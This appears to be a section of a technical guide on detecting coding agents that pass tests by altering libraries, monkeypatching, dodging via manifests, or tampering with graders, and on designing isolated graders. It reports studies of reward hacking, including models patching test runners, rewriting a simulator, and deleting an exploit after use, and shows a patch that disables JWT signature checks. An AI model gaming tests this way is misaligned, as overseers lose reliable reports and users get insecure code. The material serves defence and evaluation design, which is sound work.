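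`pip install -e .` installs a project in editable mode, so Python loads its source from the repository. The benchmark *PROBE* (2026) installs a project's dependencies first, then the project itself in editable mode, without letting pip change the dependencies again. An agent's correction to `reader.py` takes effect in the next test run and also appears in the diff. In an editable installation, `RECORD` lists files that point to the repository instead of listing the source files, so a reviewer can't use its hashes to check the project's code but can use Git.

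`pip install .` puts a separate copy of the project in `site-packages`. The agent may fix the repository, run the tests and see the same failure, because the tests load the installed copy. Editing that copy too is clumsy but harmless, since the tests then pass and the repository still contains the fix. If the agent edits only the installed copy, the deliverable lacks the fix, and the agent or the reviewer needs to make the same change in the repository, reinstall the project and rerun the tests.

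The folder layout affects which copy Python loads. If the package's folder is at the top of the repository, `python -m pytest` normally finds it there first. If the package is in a folder called `src`, Python usually finds the installed copy. A temporary line inside a test settles the matter:

```python
import tablekit
print(tablekit.__file__)
```

pytest hides printed text from passing tests unless the reviewer adds `-s`. The line should be in a test because a separate Python command may search different directories.

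A separate copy can also reveal the answer. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks that required adding features to existing projects. Some environments still contained copies of the code the agent was supposed to write, for instance in the build directory `build/lib`, package archives and an installer's cache. In one early training run, agents exploited such copies in 12.33% of all attempts at these tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

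Testing in a clean environment cannot reveal this kind of copying. Zhang and colleagues already tested each patch in an isolated environment, and the copied code passed because it worked and was now in the repository. So they removed the installed copies of the target projects, the build files and the parallel source directories.

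## Judging library behaviour replaced at run time

Because monkeypatching changes a library only in memory, the hashes in `RECORD` still match and a forced reinstall makes no difference. If the line that replaces the function is in the repository, it is part of the deliverable, and the tests will pass in a clean environment too. The reviewer has to determine which code will call the new function and whether it still does what the original did.

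### Names, objects and assignment

In Python a name refers to an object, and several names can refer to the same one. Assigning to a name makes it refer to something else but leaves the other names alone. This example uses `tablekit` again:

```python
import tablekit
from tablekit import read

tablekit.read = lambda path: []

tablekit.read("sales.csv")    # the replacement, returns an empty list
read("sales.csv")             # the original, still reads the file
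```

The second line gives this module its own name, `read`, for the function that `tablekit.read` also refers to. The assignment then points `tablekit.read` at a new function, but the module's own `read` still refers to the original. The documentation for *unittest.mock*, Python's standard tool for replacing objects in tests, therefore advises developers to patch a name where the code under test looks it up, which may not be the module that defines it.

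Whether a piece of code gets the replacement depends on how and when it imported the function:

| How the code gets the function | After the assignment to `tablekit.read` |
|---|---|
| `import tablekit`, then `tablekit.read(...)` | Calls the replacement |
| `from tablekit import read`, run before the assignment | Keeps the original |
| `from tablekit import read`, run after the assignment | Gets the replacement |
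| The same import inside a function | Looks the name up again at each call, so gets the replacement |

The last row can cause the opposite surprise. adamj.eu's *Python: Mock an inner import* (2024) explains that patching the calling module's own name has no effect there, because the function imports from the library again every time it runs.

Methods behave differently because they are attributes of a class, and all modules share the same class however they import it. The earlier patch to `requests.Response.raise_for_status` therefore affected every response in the program, including any that already existed.

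A patch can thus miss code it was meant for and reach code it wasn't. *Why your mock doesn’t work* gives the example of a test that replaces `os.listdir`, the standard function for listing files. Helper functions that also need to list files may get the fake version, depending on how they imported it. A reviewer who is unsure can ask Python where the current function comes from:

```python
import inspect, tablekit
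print(inspect.getsourcefile(tablekit.read))
```

The output should be a file inside `tablekit`. If it is a file in the repository, somebody has replaced the function. This check doesn't work for functions written in C, including many of NumPy's.

### Where the patch is

The same assignment can affect users, tests or every program on a machine:

| Where the assignment is | Who gets the replacement | Does the diff show it? |
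|---|---|---|
| A module that the application imports | Users and tests | Yes |
| A test file or `conftest.py` | Only the tests | Yes |
| A startup file in `site-packages` | Every program that uses that environment | No |

A patch in `conftest.py` only takes effect during tests, so it doesn't help users who run into the same incompatibility. A patch in the shipped code helps them too, but if the project is itself a library, the patch also changes `tablekit` for any application that imports the project. The application's developers may not know why `tablekit` behaves oddly.

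Startup files are the least visible place to replace library behaviour. According to *site*, the documentation for the Python module that sets up the search path, Python tries to import `sitecustomize` and then `usercustomize` each time it starts. It also reads the `.pth` files in `site-packages`. These normally add directories to the search path, but Python executes any line in them that begins with `import`. Python 3.15 deprecates such lines and introduces `.start` files, which list functions to call at startup. All of this code runs whether or not the program uses the library it changes.

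Startup files also have legitimate uses. For example, some build tools create a `.pth` file for an editable installation. As with the added `reader` directory, the hash check does not detect a patch in a startup file because the patch is in an extra file, but a run in a new environment reveals it.

### A shim that restores the old meaning

A compatibility shim lets old calls work with a new version of a library without changing what they mean. An unusually clean shim can restore `np.float`, a name that NumPy removed.

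For years `np.float` was another name for Python's built-in `float`. According to the release notes for NumPy 1.20, which deprecated the name, replacing it with `float` "will work identically". NumPy 1.24 removed the name, so using it now raises an error. *Error with numpy >= 1.24 (numpy.float removed)*, a bug report on the code-hosting site Heptapod, includes the full error message, with the advice to use `float` instead and the assurance that this "will not modify any behavior and is safe".

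If the project's own code uses `np.float`, the agent should simply write `float` instead. A shim makes sense when the old name is in a library that the project can't edit. Suppose an application needs `oldplot`, another made-up library, whose latest release still uses `np.float`:

```python
import numpy as np

# oldplot 1.3 uses np.float, which NumPy 1.24 removed.
# Delete this once oldplot 1.4 is out.
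if not hasattr(np, "float"):
    np.float = float

import oldplot
```

The assignment comes before the import because `oldplot` may use the name while it loads. Once assigned, `np.float` refers to the same object as in NumPy 1.19, so the shim cannot change the result for any input.

A similar line with `np.float64` would look just as reasonable but would be wrong. According to the 1.20 notes, switching to NumPy's type can subtly change results when a program converts single numbers, for example in division by zero. In Python, `float(1) / 0` raises an exception, whereas `np.float64(1) / 0` gives infinity and a warning. If `oldplot` catches that exception to skip empty columns, it would start plotting infinities.

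The version condition matters more for `np.bool`, which was once another name for Python's `bool` and disappeared in the same release. NumPy's notes for 1.24 warned that some of the removed names would later refer to NumPy's own types, and in version 2.0 `np.bool` came back as NumPy's boolean type. The same four lines of thought therefore lead to different results:

| Shim | With NumPy 1.24 to 1.26 | With NumPy 2 |
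|---|---|---|
| `np.float = float` | Restores the old meaning | Restores the old meaning |
| `np.float = np.float64` | Changes some results | Changes some results |
| `np.bool = bool` | Restores the old meaning | Overwrites NumPy's own type |
| `np.bool = bool`, only if the name is missing | Restores the old meaning | Does nothing |

The third line can break libraries unrelated to the original problem. With NumPy 2, `isinstance(np.array([True])[0], np.bool)` is true, but the shim makes it false because the elements of a NumPy array are not Python booleans. Adding the condition prevents this, but the old code then gets NumPy's type where it expected Python's, so that code still needs to be corrected. Astral's *numpy-deprecated-type-alias (NPY001)*, a rule in an automatic code checker, flags the removed names except `np.bool` and `np.long`, because both returned with different meanings.

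An agent can often avoid monkeypatching altogether by putting the choice in a module of the project's own. NumPy 2.0 deprecated `np.trapz` in favour of `np.trapezoid`, for instance:

```python
# compat.py
try:
    from numpy import trapezoid
except ImportError:
    from numpy import trapz as trapezoid
```

`compat.py` affects only the modules that import `trapezoid` from it and leaves NumPy unchanged. This can't help `oldplot`, which looks up `np.float` in NumPy directly.

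### A patch that switches off a check

PyJWT is a Python library for JSON Web Tokens. A server gives a user one of these tokens at login, and the user's browser sends it back with later requests. The token contains statements, called claims, about who the user is and when the login expires. Anyone can read or write claims, so the server adds a signature computed with a secret key and checks it whenever the token comes back.

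A token also names the algorithm behind its signature. Since an attacker can write anything there, the application has to decide for itself which algorithms to accept. PyJWT has warned about calls that leave this out since version 1.5.1, and according to PyJWT's changelog, version 2.0.0 made the list of algorithms compulsory by default. This function, written for version 1, therefore stops working:

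```python
import jwt

KEY = "a-secret-of-at-least-32-characters"

def user(token):
    return jwt.decode(token, KEY)["sub"]
```

The repair is to write `jwt.decode(token, KEY, algorithms=["HS256"])`, where HS256 is the algorithm the application already uses to sign its tokens. An agent could also add this patch:

```python
real_decode = jwt.decode

def decode(token, key="", **kwargs):
    return real_decode(token, options={"verify_signature": False})

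jwt.decode = decode
```

The project's test creates a valid token and checks that `user` returns the right name, so it passes with either change. But the patched function never uses the key, so anyone can write a token that names the administrator and get in.

Turning off the signature check also turns off others. According to PyJWT's *API Reference*, the checks on the expiry time, the intended audience and the issuer all take their default from `verify_signature`:

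| Token | Original code with PyJWT 2 | With `algorithms=["HS256"]` | With the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Error | Accepted | Accepted |
| Signed with another key | Error | Rejected | Accepted |
| Expired | Error | Rejected | Accepted |
| Meant for another application | Error | Rejected | Accepted |

The harm depends on where the agent puts the patch. A patch in `conftest.py` makes the tests pass while nobody can log in to the real application, which people will notice within minutes. A patch in the application's own code lets forged tokens through, and everything appears to work. The vulnerability is even harder to find if another module ran `from jwt import decode` before the patch and names its algorithms correctly, because that part of the application will still reject forgeries.

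The option alone does not prove a hack. PyJWT's *Usage Examples* shows how to read claims without validation and warns that a program cannot trust them. An application might skip validation to display a token's contents in an error log. The application in the example is at fault because it then uses the unverified name to decide who the user is.

### Inputs that should fail

More tests with valid tokens would not have caught the patch. The application should accept every valid token and reject all others, but a test with a valid token shows only that the application accepts that token. With the check removed, the application accepts almost every well-formed token, so these tests all pass. Only a test with an invalid token can show that the application accepts tokens it should reject.

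So a reviewer should test any patch to a function that can refuse something with inputs it ought to refuse. Here that means a forged token:

```python
import pytest

def test_forged_token():
    token = jwt.encode({"sub": "admin"}, "x" * 32, algorithm="HS256")
    with pytest.raises(jwt.InvalidSignatureError):
        user(token)
```

The test requires `InvalidSignatureError` because that exception shows that PyJWT checked the signature and found it wrong. A test that accepted any exception would pass on the original code, which rejects every token under PyJWT 2 because the call omits the list of algorithms. The valid-token test is still necessary, since a function that rejects every token is useless even though it has no security hole.

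The choice of bad input also matters. An expired token would expose the patch above, but not a version that adds `"verify_exp": True`. PyJWT has let programs check claims without checking signatures since version 2.1.0, so the second patch would reject the expired token and still accept a forged token that has not expired.

A subtler patch could pass both tests by keeping signature checking on and filling in the missing argument with whatever algorithm the token names. PyJWT would accept the valid token and reject the forged and expired ones. Its documentation warns against this because the sender of the token then chooses how the application checks it. PyJWT blocks some known attacks of this type, and version 2.13.0 closed two more gaps, but an application shouldn't rely on that. A reviewer without a background in security is unlikely to think of a token that would expose the flaw, so for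 code like this, reading the library's warnings is safer than depending on a couple of extra tests.

The same reasoning applies to `raise_for_status`. With the function disabled, a test passes if the server replies normally but fails if the server returns an error. For functions that convert data without rejecting any, the useful test inputs are those for which the old and new functions could return different results, such as the query string that `url_decode` and `unquote` handled differently.

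### Ordinary test doubles

Tests often replace parts of a library on purpose. A test double, often called a mock, stands in for something slow, unreliable or hard to control, such as a payment service. Test doubles work by the same rebinding of names, and pytest's own tool for this is called `monkeypatch`.

According to pytest's *How to monkeypatch/mock modules and environments*, `monkeypatch` undoes every change when the test or fixture that used it has finished. (A fixture is setup code that tests can share.) The assignment to `jwt.decode`, however, lasts until the process ends.

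The behaviour that the test double replaces matters more. A test of what the account page displays can reasonably replace `jwt.decode` with a function that returns a fixed user, because it isn't testing token verification. But using the same replacement in a test of whether the application rejects forged tokens removes the check being tested.

Even a well-chosen double can hide an incompatibility, since it behaves the same whatever version of the library is installed. The `autospec` option in `unittest.mock` reduces the problem by giving the mock the same attributes and arguments as the real object. It would not help with PyJWT, because the `algorithms` argument still defaults to `None` and `jwt.decode(token, KEY)` therefore fits the function's signature. An autospecced mock would accept this call even though the real function rejects it, so at least one test has to use the real library.

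Agents seem to use mocks more than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that contained settings files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. They attributed 48,563 of the commits to agents, based on the author and co-author fields. To find mocks, they searched the test files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub", "fake" or "monkeypatch". In samples they checked by hand, all 500 agent labels and 94 of 100 mock labels were correct.

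Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent commits. (The detailed results show that these are shares of test commits, not of all commits as the abstract says.) Agents also changed tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% of non-agent commits. Multiplied together, these figures imply that about 8% of all agent commits added a mock, compared with about 3% of all non-agent commits.

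The gap is poor evidence of hacking, which the study did not measure. The method counts names and does not show whether a mock replaced the behaviour being tested. Agents may also have had different work, such as writing the first tests for code that calls web services, where mocks are normal. Some commits in the comparison group probably contain unlabelled agent work. The search would also have missed both patches in this section, even in a test file, because neither `np.float = float` nor `jwt.decode = decode` contains any of its search terms. Hora and Robbes conclude only that mocks may be easier for agents to generate but less effective at checking real interactions, so projects should give agents guidance on using them.

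### Patches to clocks and test runners

The tools that measure an agent's work are libraries too, and code running in the same process can replace their functions. Suppose a test requires a report to finish within two seconds:

```python
start = time.perf_counter()
build_report()
assert time.perf_counter() - start < 2
```

If an agent replaces `time.perf_counter` with a function that always returns 0, the measured time is 0 seconds and the test passes however slow the report is. This is a hack because the test was about elapsed time, and it is hard to defend as a repair because nothing was wrong with the clock. In other tests, replacing a clock can be good practice. PyJWT's example of an expired token waits 32 seconds for the token to expire, but a developer testing a month-long login would have to fake the date.

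Models have been monkeypatching their evaluations since at least 2025. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that year that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked the reward in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Their methods included monkeypatching and inspecting the functions that were running. Both models are long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence of how often today's agents hack rewards.

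Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to study the opportunity for such hacks. In this system, a coding agent examines a benchmark for weaknesses and then tries to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks. The agent must use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions available to a model under test. It achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks.

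One of the ten was SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. SWE-bench applies the agent's patch and runs the tests in the same container, then scores the patch on the reported results. It restores the test files on its list, but a submission can contain other code that makes the test runner report passes while the library remains broken. The same weakness exists in any setup where the tests run alongside the agent's code, and the remedy is to separate the grader from the agent's environment.

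BenchJack was told to look for exploits, so its scores show what was possible, not how often agents cheat without being told to. The weaknesses were often fixable. When Wang and colleagues alternated attacks with repairs on four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, the share of tasks BenchJack could hack fell from nearly 100% to under 10%.

A reviewer would normally see this kind of change in a pull request, because the code that alters the test runner has to be somewhere in the submission. Most edits to test settings are harmless, such as registering a new fixture or silencing a known warning. An edit that changes how tests report their outcomes deserves an explanation, and the simplest check is to restore the old settings and run the tests again. That works only if the code is still there. Wang and colleagues mention a case, documented by Anthropic, in which its Mythos Preview model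 deleted its exploit after running it. Because a patch in memory disappears when the process ends, the repository would look clean after such a deletion.

### What to check in a run-time patch

When a patch to a library's behaviour appears in an agent's work, a reviewer should check four things:

- Scope. Find out which code gets the replacement, and whether that includes users, tests or other libraries. A shim in the project's own `compat.py` is preferable to one that changes the library for the whole process.
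- Condition on the version. The patch should apply only where the old behaviour is missing. Running the tests with the oldest and newest versions the manifest accepts will show whether the condition works.
- Meaning. Look up what the old function did in the library's release notes, then try inputs that it should refuse or that the replacement might treat differently.
- Removal date. A comment should name the release that will make the patch unnecessary. PyJWT's developers were still removing shims for Python 2 in version 2.0.0, the release that dropped Python 2 itself. A test that fails once `oldplot` 1.4 is installed would remind the maintainers better than a comment can.

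## Building a grader that notices changed libraries

A human reviewer who doubts a result can try another environment or ask for an explanation. An automated grader has to judge thousands of attempts without help, so its builders must decide in advance which libraries the tests will run with.

### Where the tests run

A grader can run the tests in one of three places:

- The agent's container, with every library as the agent left it.
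- A prebuilt image, which is a fresh copy of the environment the agent started from. The grader applies the agent's diff there but installs nothing.
- A rebuilt environment. The grader applies the diff to a clean copy of the repository and installs what the submitted manifest or lockfile asks for.

Suppose the project's monthly report loses its last row with `tablekit` 4.16, and the prebuilt image contains that version. Three agents have to repair the report. One edits `reader.py` in `site-packages`, one adds `tablekit!=4.16` to the manifest, and one writes a `conftest.py` that gives the tests a corrected `tablekit.read`. A fourth agent has to make the project work with 4.16 but adds `tablekit<4.16` instead.

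| Submission | Right verdict | Agent's container | Prebuilt image | Rebuilt environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit in `site-packages` | Fail | Passes, wrongly | Fails | Fails |
| `tablekit!=4.16`, to repair the report | Pass | Passes | Fails, wrongly | Passes |
| `tablekit<4.16`, when the task was to support 4.16 | Fail | Passes, wrongly | Fails | Passes, wrongly |
| Patch in `conftest.py` | Fail | Passes, wrongly | Passes, wrongly | Passes, wrongly |

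Grading in the agent's container passes every change. The other two designs differ only on changes to the manifest, and each gets one of them wrong. All three designs pass the patch in `conftest.py` because it is part of the diff.

### An honest change that fails

A prebuilt image starts quickly, needs no network and gives every attempt the same libraries. But a change to the manifest has no effect until an installer runs. After the grader applies the diff that adds `tablekit!=4.16`, version 4.16 is still installed, so the last row is still missing when the tests run.

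In training, this error can reward the wrong attempt. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents that makes eight attempts at each task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, as the MiMo developers do. Suppose seven attempts exclude 4.16 in the manifest and one patches `conftest.py`. With a prebuilt image, only the patch passes. The average reward is 1/8 = 0.125, so the hack gets an advantage of +0.875 and each honest repair gets −0.125. If all eight attempts had been honest, every reward would have been 0, and the system would have dropped the group because equal rewards provide no training signal.

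Task builders can reduce the problem by installing the libraries that the developers' fix needs. That helps an agent that makes the same choice as the developers, but not one that chooses a different working version.

### A dodge that passes

A rebuild installs the library versions the agent specified, so the agent can choose the conditions of its own test. With `tablekit<4.16` in the manifest, the installer picks 4.15, the report includes its last row, and the report's tests pass. Held-out tests that fail with the old version, like those in DepBench, would catch this, but many upgrades have no such tests.

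The verdict can also depend on when the grader runs. Suppose the manifest requires `tablekit>=4.0` and version 4.17 fixes the bug. If the grader rebuilds the environment after that release, it installs 4.17, and an agent that submitted an empty diff passes.

A manifest can contain more than names and versions. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents on a project whose `requirements.txt` included an `--extra-index-url` line, which makes pip search an additional package registry, in this case one controlled by an attacker. Haiku and Cursor installed from it in all 10 runs, and Sonnet did so in 7 of 10. An agent could also put such a line in its own submission. A grader that passes the file straight to pip might then install an altered `tablekit` with an ordinary version number.

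### A procedure that combines the designs

The following steps give the right verdict on all four submissions:

1. Rebuild the environment from the submitted manifest, using a package index that the grader controls.
2. Restore the protected tests and test configuration.
3. Check that the tests load the library versions the task requires.
4. Run the held-out tests.
5. Run the same tests in the agent's container and compare the results.

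For a small Python project, the first four steps could look like this:

```
cp -r /grader/original /work && cd /work
git apply /submission/agent.patch
python3.12 -m venv /env
/env/bin/python -m pip install --index-url "$INDEX" \
    -r requirements.txt -r /grader/test-tools.txt

rm -rf tests conftest.py pytest.ini
cp -r /grader/protected/. .
chmod -R a-w /env

/env/bin/python -m pytest -c pytest.ini tests
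```

The rebuild exposes the edit in `site-packages` and lets the honest manifest change take effect. The second step removes the patch in `conftest.py`. The version check, one of the protected tests, rejects `tablekit<4.16`.

Pip reads manifest lines that name another index even when the command specifies one. Before running pip, the grader should therefore reject such lines and block network access to every address except the specified index. A requirement that points to a fork or to a package file in the repository can be legitimate, but it needs a closer look because it can bring in an edited library.

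`test-tools.txt` pins the version of pytest. Because pip reads it together with the agent's manifest, a submission that pins an older pytest causes a conflict instead of quietly changing which tests run.

Some projects keep their dependencies and their pytest settings in one file, `pyproject.toml`, so the grader can't restore the original file without undoing legitimate dependency changes. Instead, the grader can run pytest with the option `-c pytest.ini`, which makes pytest use the grader's settings.

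Restoring the tests also discards legitimate corrections to them. If the original test contains a mistake, as with the mistyped header, the task's builders have to correct the held-out copy.

Rebuilding from clean files isn't enough if the submission controls the check itself. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The grader applied the agent's patch in a separate environment and rebuilt the project from scratch. But the patch turned on a setting that skips Lean's central proof check, so an invalid proof received full reward. A grader has to protect settings like this one from changes by the submission.

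The submitted code can also change files while the tests are running. In another task from the same study, an agent had to write a program that generates movements for a two-legged robot. When the grader ran it, the program rewrote the simulator's model of the robot, reducing the masses of its parts to almost nothing and removing the damping from its joints. Nearly any movement then satisfied the simulator's checks. The script makes the libraries read-only because a submission could rewrite `reader.py` in the same way when the tests import the project. A separate user account should run the last command, since the owner of the files could make them writable again. Read-only files don't prevent monkeypatching in the project's own code, so functions that should reject bad input still need to be tested with it.

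Finally, the grader needs a list of required tests. Liu and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if every test on the list appears in the results and passes, so a missing test counts as a failure even if the test runner reports no errors.

### Comparing the two results

The fifth step helps explain the verdict, but it cannot turn a failure into a pass, because the agent may have altered anything in its own container, including pytest. Both runs should use the agent's code with the restored tests, so that any difference in results comes from the libraries or other surrounding software.

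| Agent's container | Rebuilt environment | Likely explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The submission contains what it needs | Pass, if the version check agrees |
| Pass | Fail | The result depends on something outside the submission | Fail, then compare the libraries |
| Fail | Pass | The agent's installation was out of date or damaged | Pass, if the version check agrees |
| Fail | Fail | The work is unfinished or wrong | Fail |

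A rebuild can fail for reasons outside the agent's control, such as a registry that is down. Zhang and colleagues record a reward of 0 for infrastructure failures but exclude those attempts from training. If the rebuild fails because the agent wrote a manifest with conflicting requirements, the attempt should count as an ordinary failure.

Rebuilding every environment would be slow and is usually unnecessary. If the diff doesn't change the manifest, the lockfile or the build files, the grader can use an image it built earlier from the same files. It can also save each new environment and reuse it for later attempts with the same manifest.

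Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested such protection in machine-learning tasks where agents could alter the scoring script or read the test data while training a model. When they protected only one of these, scripted attacks through the other succeeded in all 120 runs with each of two language models. Protecting both stopped every attack. Scoring with clean code from outside the workspace increased median running time by about 25–31% when agents worked freely, while full protection added only about 2% when agents changed nothing. The models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, were weak by today's standards, so the attacks are better evidence about the defences than about current agents.

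### Testing the grader

A grader is a program, so it needs its own tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company trained its open-weight model Beam, gives a useful minimum for terminal tasks. A script containing the reference solution had to receive full reward in all five attempts, and a script that did nothing had to receive zero in all five.

These two checks would not expose the errors in the table of submissions. A grader that uses a prebuilt image passes a reference solution that changes only the project's code and fails an empty diff, but it still rejects an honest manifest change. The grader's tests should therefore include the four submissions, each with its known verdict.

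Reflection also had an agent attack each terminal task. The agent received a list of known reward hacks and tried to get full reward with an incomplete or incorrect solution. Reflection removed every task where the agent succeeded. This can find weaknesses that the builders didn't think of, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none are left.

### How much isolation removes

Zheng and colleagues evaluated six ways of isolating an agent from its grader. They selected 456 runs for close study from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Human reviewers found 419 separate episodes of reward hacking in 314 of the selected runs. These episodes covered 178 tasks, some of which were versions of the same task. The selected runs were not a random sample, so the 69% hacking rate can't be generalized to all runs. For each episode, the researchers asked whether each isolation method alone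 would have made the hack impossible.

They sorted the weaknesses into seven categories. Four matter most here: the agent sees hidden information, the agent changes something the grader relies on, undeclared material enters the grading, and the score comes from a source the agent controls.

| Measure, used alone | What it removed |
|---|---|
| A separate environment for grading | 82–95% of the affected tasks in these four categories |
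| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of what a separate environment removed in the hidden-information category |
| Making task files read-only | A third of the tasks where agents could change something the grader relied on |
| Running the agent as an ordinary user without administrator rights | About half of the affected tasks in the first two categories |
| Restricting system calls and privileges | 2% |
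| Blocking outgoing network connections | 2% |

A separate environment was clearly the most effective. It was also the only measure that removed any cases of undeclared material or untrusted scores.

Read-only files did less because they protected the task's files but not everything else that affects how a test runs. Agents could still modify packages, use altered search paths or import hooks to change how Python finds or loads a module, or make changes through a running service or the submission itself. Zheng and colleagues list these routes together, so the results don't show how often agents modified packages. But the explanation fits the edit to `reader.py`, because protecting the tests doesn't protect a library in a writable `site-packages`. A separate environment removes the effect of the edit because the agent's copy of the library isn't carried over.

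The percentages probably overstate the benefit in practice, because the researchers worked from recorded attempts and did not rerun the agents with each measure in place. An agent blocked from one workaround may try another.

Two categories did not improve with any of the six measures. The first covers graders that treat a crash, a timeout or a skipped step as success. In a rebuild, that could mean pip fails, no tests run, and the grader reports no failures. The second covers checks that don't establish what the task intended, and it includes the `tablekit<4.16` dodge. The agent can submit that dodge openly through the manifest, so the version check will stop it but no form of isolation will.

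### What developers of models do

Reflection evaluates each submitted patch in an environment separate from the one the agent used, so changes to the agent's environment don't carry over. When the task is to add back a feature that Reflection removed from a project, the grader also rejects unauthorised changes to import hooks and the settings that select tests. This would catch some patches in the test setup, though the report doesn't describe the rules in detail.

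Reflection's terminal tasks originally ran the grader in the same environment as the agent. The company found that this was "generally not robust to reward hacking" and gave the grader its own environment. This separation is harder when the environment is part of what the agent must deliver. For example, one of Zhang and colleagues' terminal tasks requires the agent to install its dependencies, train a model and leave a server running. A fresh container that receives only a diff would have no server to test. The grader could run installation and startup scripts written by the agent, but the task instructions would have to require them.

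In Maco-RL, their training system, Zhang and colleagues remove installed copies of the project under repair and Git history that contains the fixes. They also restore protected test files before grading. In feature-development tasks, tests of both the new feature and the existing behaviour must pass.

Liu and colleagues use containers that block outgoing connections by default, except for a link to the training system and a package proxy, a server that fetches libraries on the agent's behalf. They enforce the block in the network rather than through proxy settings inside the container, which an agent can see and remove. When a container starts, it tests the block by trying to reach three addresses that should be unreachable. If it reaches any of them, the agent's attempt fails.

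For SWE-bench Pro, one of their benchmarks, the researchers also provide the package proxy during grading. The paper gives `go.mod`, the manifest of a Go project, as the example. This is a practical compromise between a prebuilt image and a full rebuild, presumably because Go downloads the libraries that a changed manifest names when it builds the project. SWE-bench Verified has no such access, and the researchers had to drop nine of its 500 tasks because the reference tests need the internet, in some cases to send data to a public test website.

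The training system also deletes later Git history from each container, but Liu and colleagues found that a failed deletion doesn't stop an attempt. One training run went 240 steps without the protection before anyone noticed, so the system now checks that no references to later history remain. Similarly, a version check can't rely on pip having finished without an error.

### Why a package registry still leaks fixes

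A package proxy lets agents install what they need without giving them access to the rest of the internet. But it also lets them install newer releases of the project they are repairing, which is how the agent in the pytest case from *MiMo-V2.6* got the repaired source.

Tests at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, also show how much leaked fixes can raise a score. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that a model examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the published fix. When Cursor removed the Git history and restricted the network, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

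This seems to conflict with the 2% that Zheng and colleagues attribute to blocking the network, but the hacks they studied were mostly local. SWE-bench Pro consists of old bugs from public projects, whose fixes are often online.

Cursor's restricted setup still let agents access selected package registries, so the lower scores may include some fixes that they found in newer releases. Jain gives no figure for this.

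A package index frozen at the task's date prevents the agent from installing a fix released later. Suppose a task starts from `tablekit`'s repository as it was on 1 June, and version 4.17 is released with the fix on 20 June. The registry records when each file was uploaded, so the frozen index can leave out anything uploaded after 1 June. The agent can still install every library it could have used then, but a request for 4.17 fails.

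Filtering by upload date is safer than blocking versions above 4.16, because the maintainers may also put the fix into an older series and publish it as 4.15.1 in July. That release would have a lower number than the faulty one but still contain the answer.

The cutoff date should be the date of the code the agent starts from, or at least earlier than the first public version of the fix. The proxy also has to enforce the cutoff, because an agent can leave out the `--exclude-newer` option in Astral's uv, which ignores later uploads.

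A frozen index also makes grading more consistent. If the grader uses the same index as the agent, `tablekit>=4.0` always resolves to the same version, and a later release can't turn an empty diff into a pass. Reflection looks for different grades on identical or very similar patches as a sign of trouble in its training tasks. A frozen index makes changing libraries an unlikely cause of those differences.

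Some copies of the fix can remain. The image may already contain a newer release, and libraries sometimes include copies of other libraries. For example, pip includes a copy of `requests`, so a recent pip could contain the fix for an old `requests` bug. Registries for other package managers need the same cut-off date. A model may also have learned the fix from its training data, which no index can prevent.

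### Tasks that need current packages

A frozen index is wrong for tasks that depend on recent releases. *VulnBump* (2026) tests whether agents can replace libraries that have known security flaws while keeping a project's build and tests working. In one setup the agent is told which version to install, and in another it has to find a safe version itself. If the index stopped at the date of the project's last change, the safe version might be missing, and an agent that did everything right would then fail.

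For such a task, the cut-off should be the date of the request, when a fixed release is available. The version check also has to accept any release without the flaw, since there may be several. When the agent works on a user's current project, there is normally no published answer to hide and so no reason to freeze the index.

Benchmark builders who need both old bugs and current libraries can block downloads of only the project under repair and leave the rest of the registry open. An agent repairing `tablekit` can work from the repository and rarely needs a published copy. Blocking one project is easier than maintaining a frozen index, but it misses copies of the project inside other packages, and the libraries will still change from month to month.

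A grader for tasks that need current packages should check the versions that the task requires and leave the agent free to choose the others. The tool yul instead requires every library to be up to date, and the version that *YUL* (2026) describes applies this rule to ranges as well as exact pins. The rule is useful in a new project, but on the day after `tablekit` 4.16 came out, it would also have blocked `tablekit!=4.16`, the honest repair, because that line excludes the latest release.

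## Reading diffs and trajectories, by people and by models

A grader that rebuilds the environment can find out that a pass is false, but not how the agent got it. For that, someone has to read the trajectory, and with thousands of runs the reader is usually another model. The final diff contains only part of what the reader needs:

| Evidence | In the final diff | In the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
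| Install commands | Their effect on the manifest or lockfile, if the agent saved it | The command, and the versions the installer added and removed |
| Edits outside the repository | Nothing | The edit itself, if the agent made it directly |
| The error before the change | Nothing | The message, if the agent displayed it |
| The reason for the change | A comment, if there is one | What the agent wrote at the time |
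| Abandoned attempts | Nothing | Each attempt, including those the agent undid |

The trajectory has gaps too. If the agent runs a script, the record may contain only the script's name and a line of output, even if the script rewrote many files in `site-packages`.

Earlier drafts of a submission can show what a change was for. In the robot task that Zheng and colleagues describe, the submitted program made the simulated robot almost weightless. The edit history includes a revision that only helped the program find the simulator's model file during grading. Since the agent was debugging its tampering, the tampering is very unlikely to have been an accident.

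### A run to review

Suppose a user writes: "We have to move to `tablekit` 4.16 for a security fix. Please make the monthly report work with it." The project also uses `reportgen`, the made-up library whose version 2.2 does not accept `tablekit` 4.16. The agent takes six steps:

| Step | Command or edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
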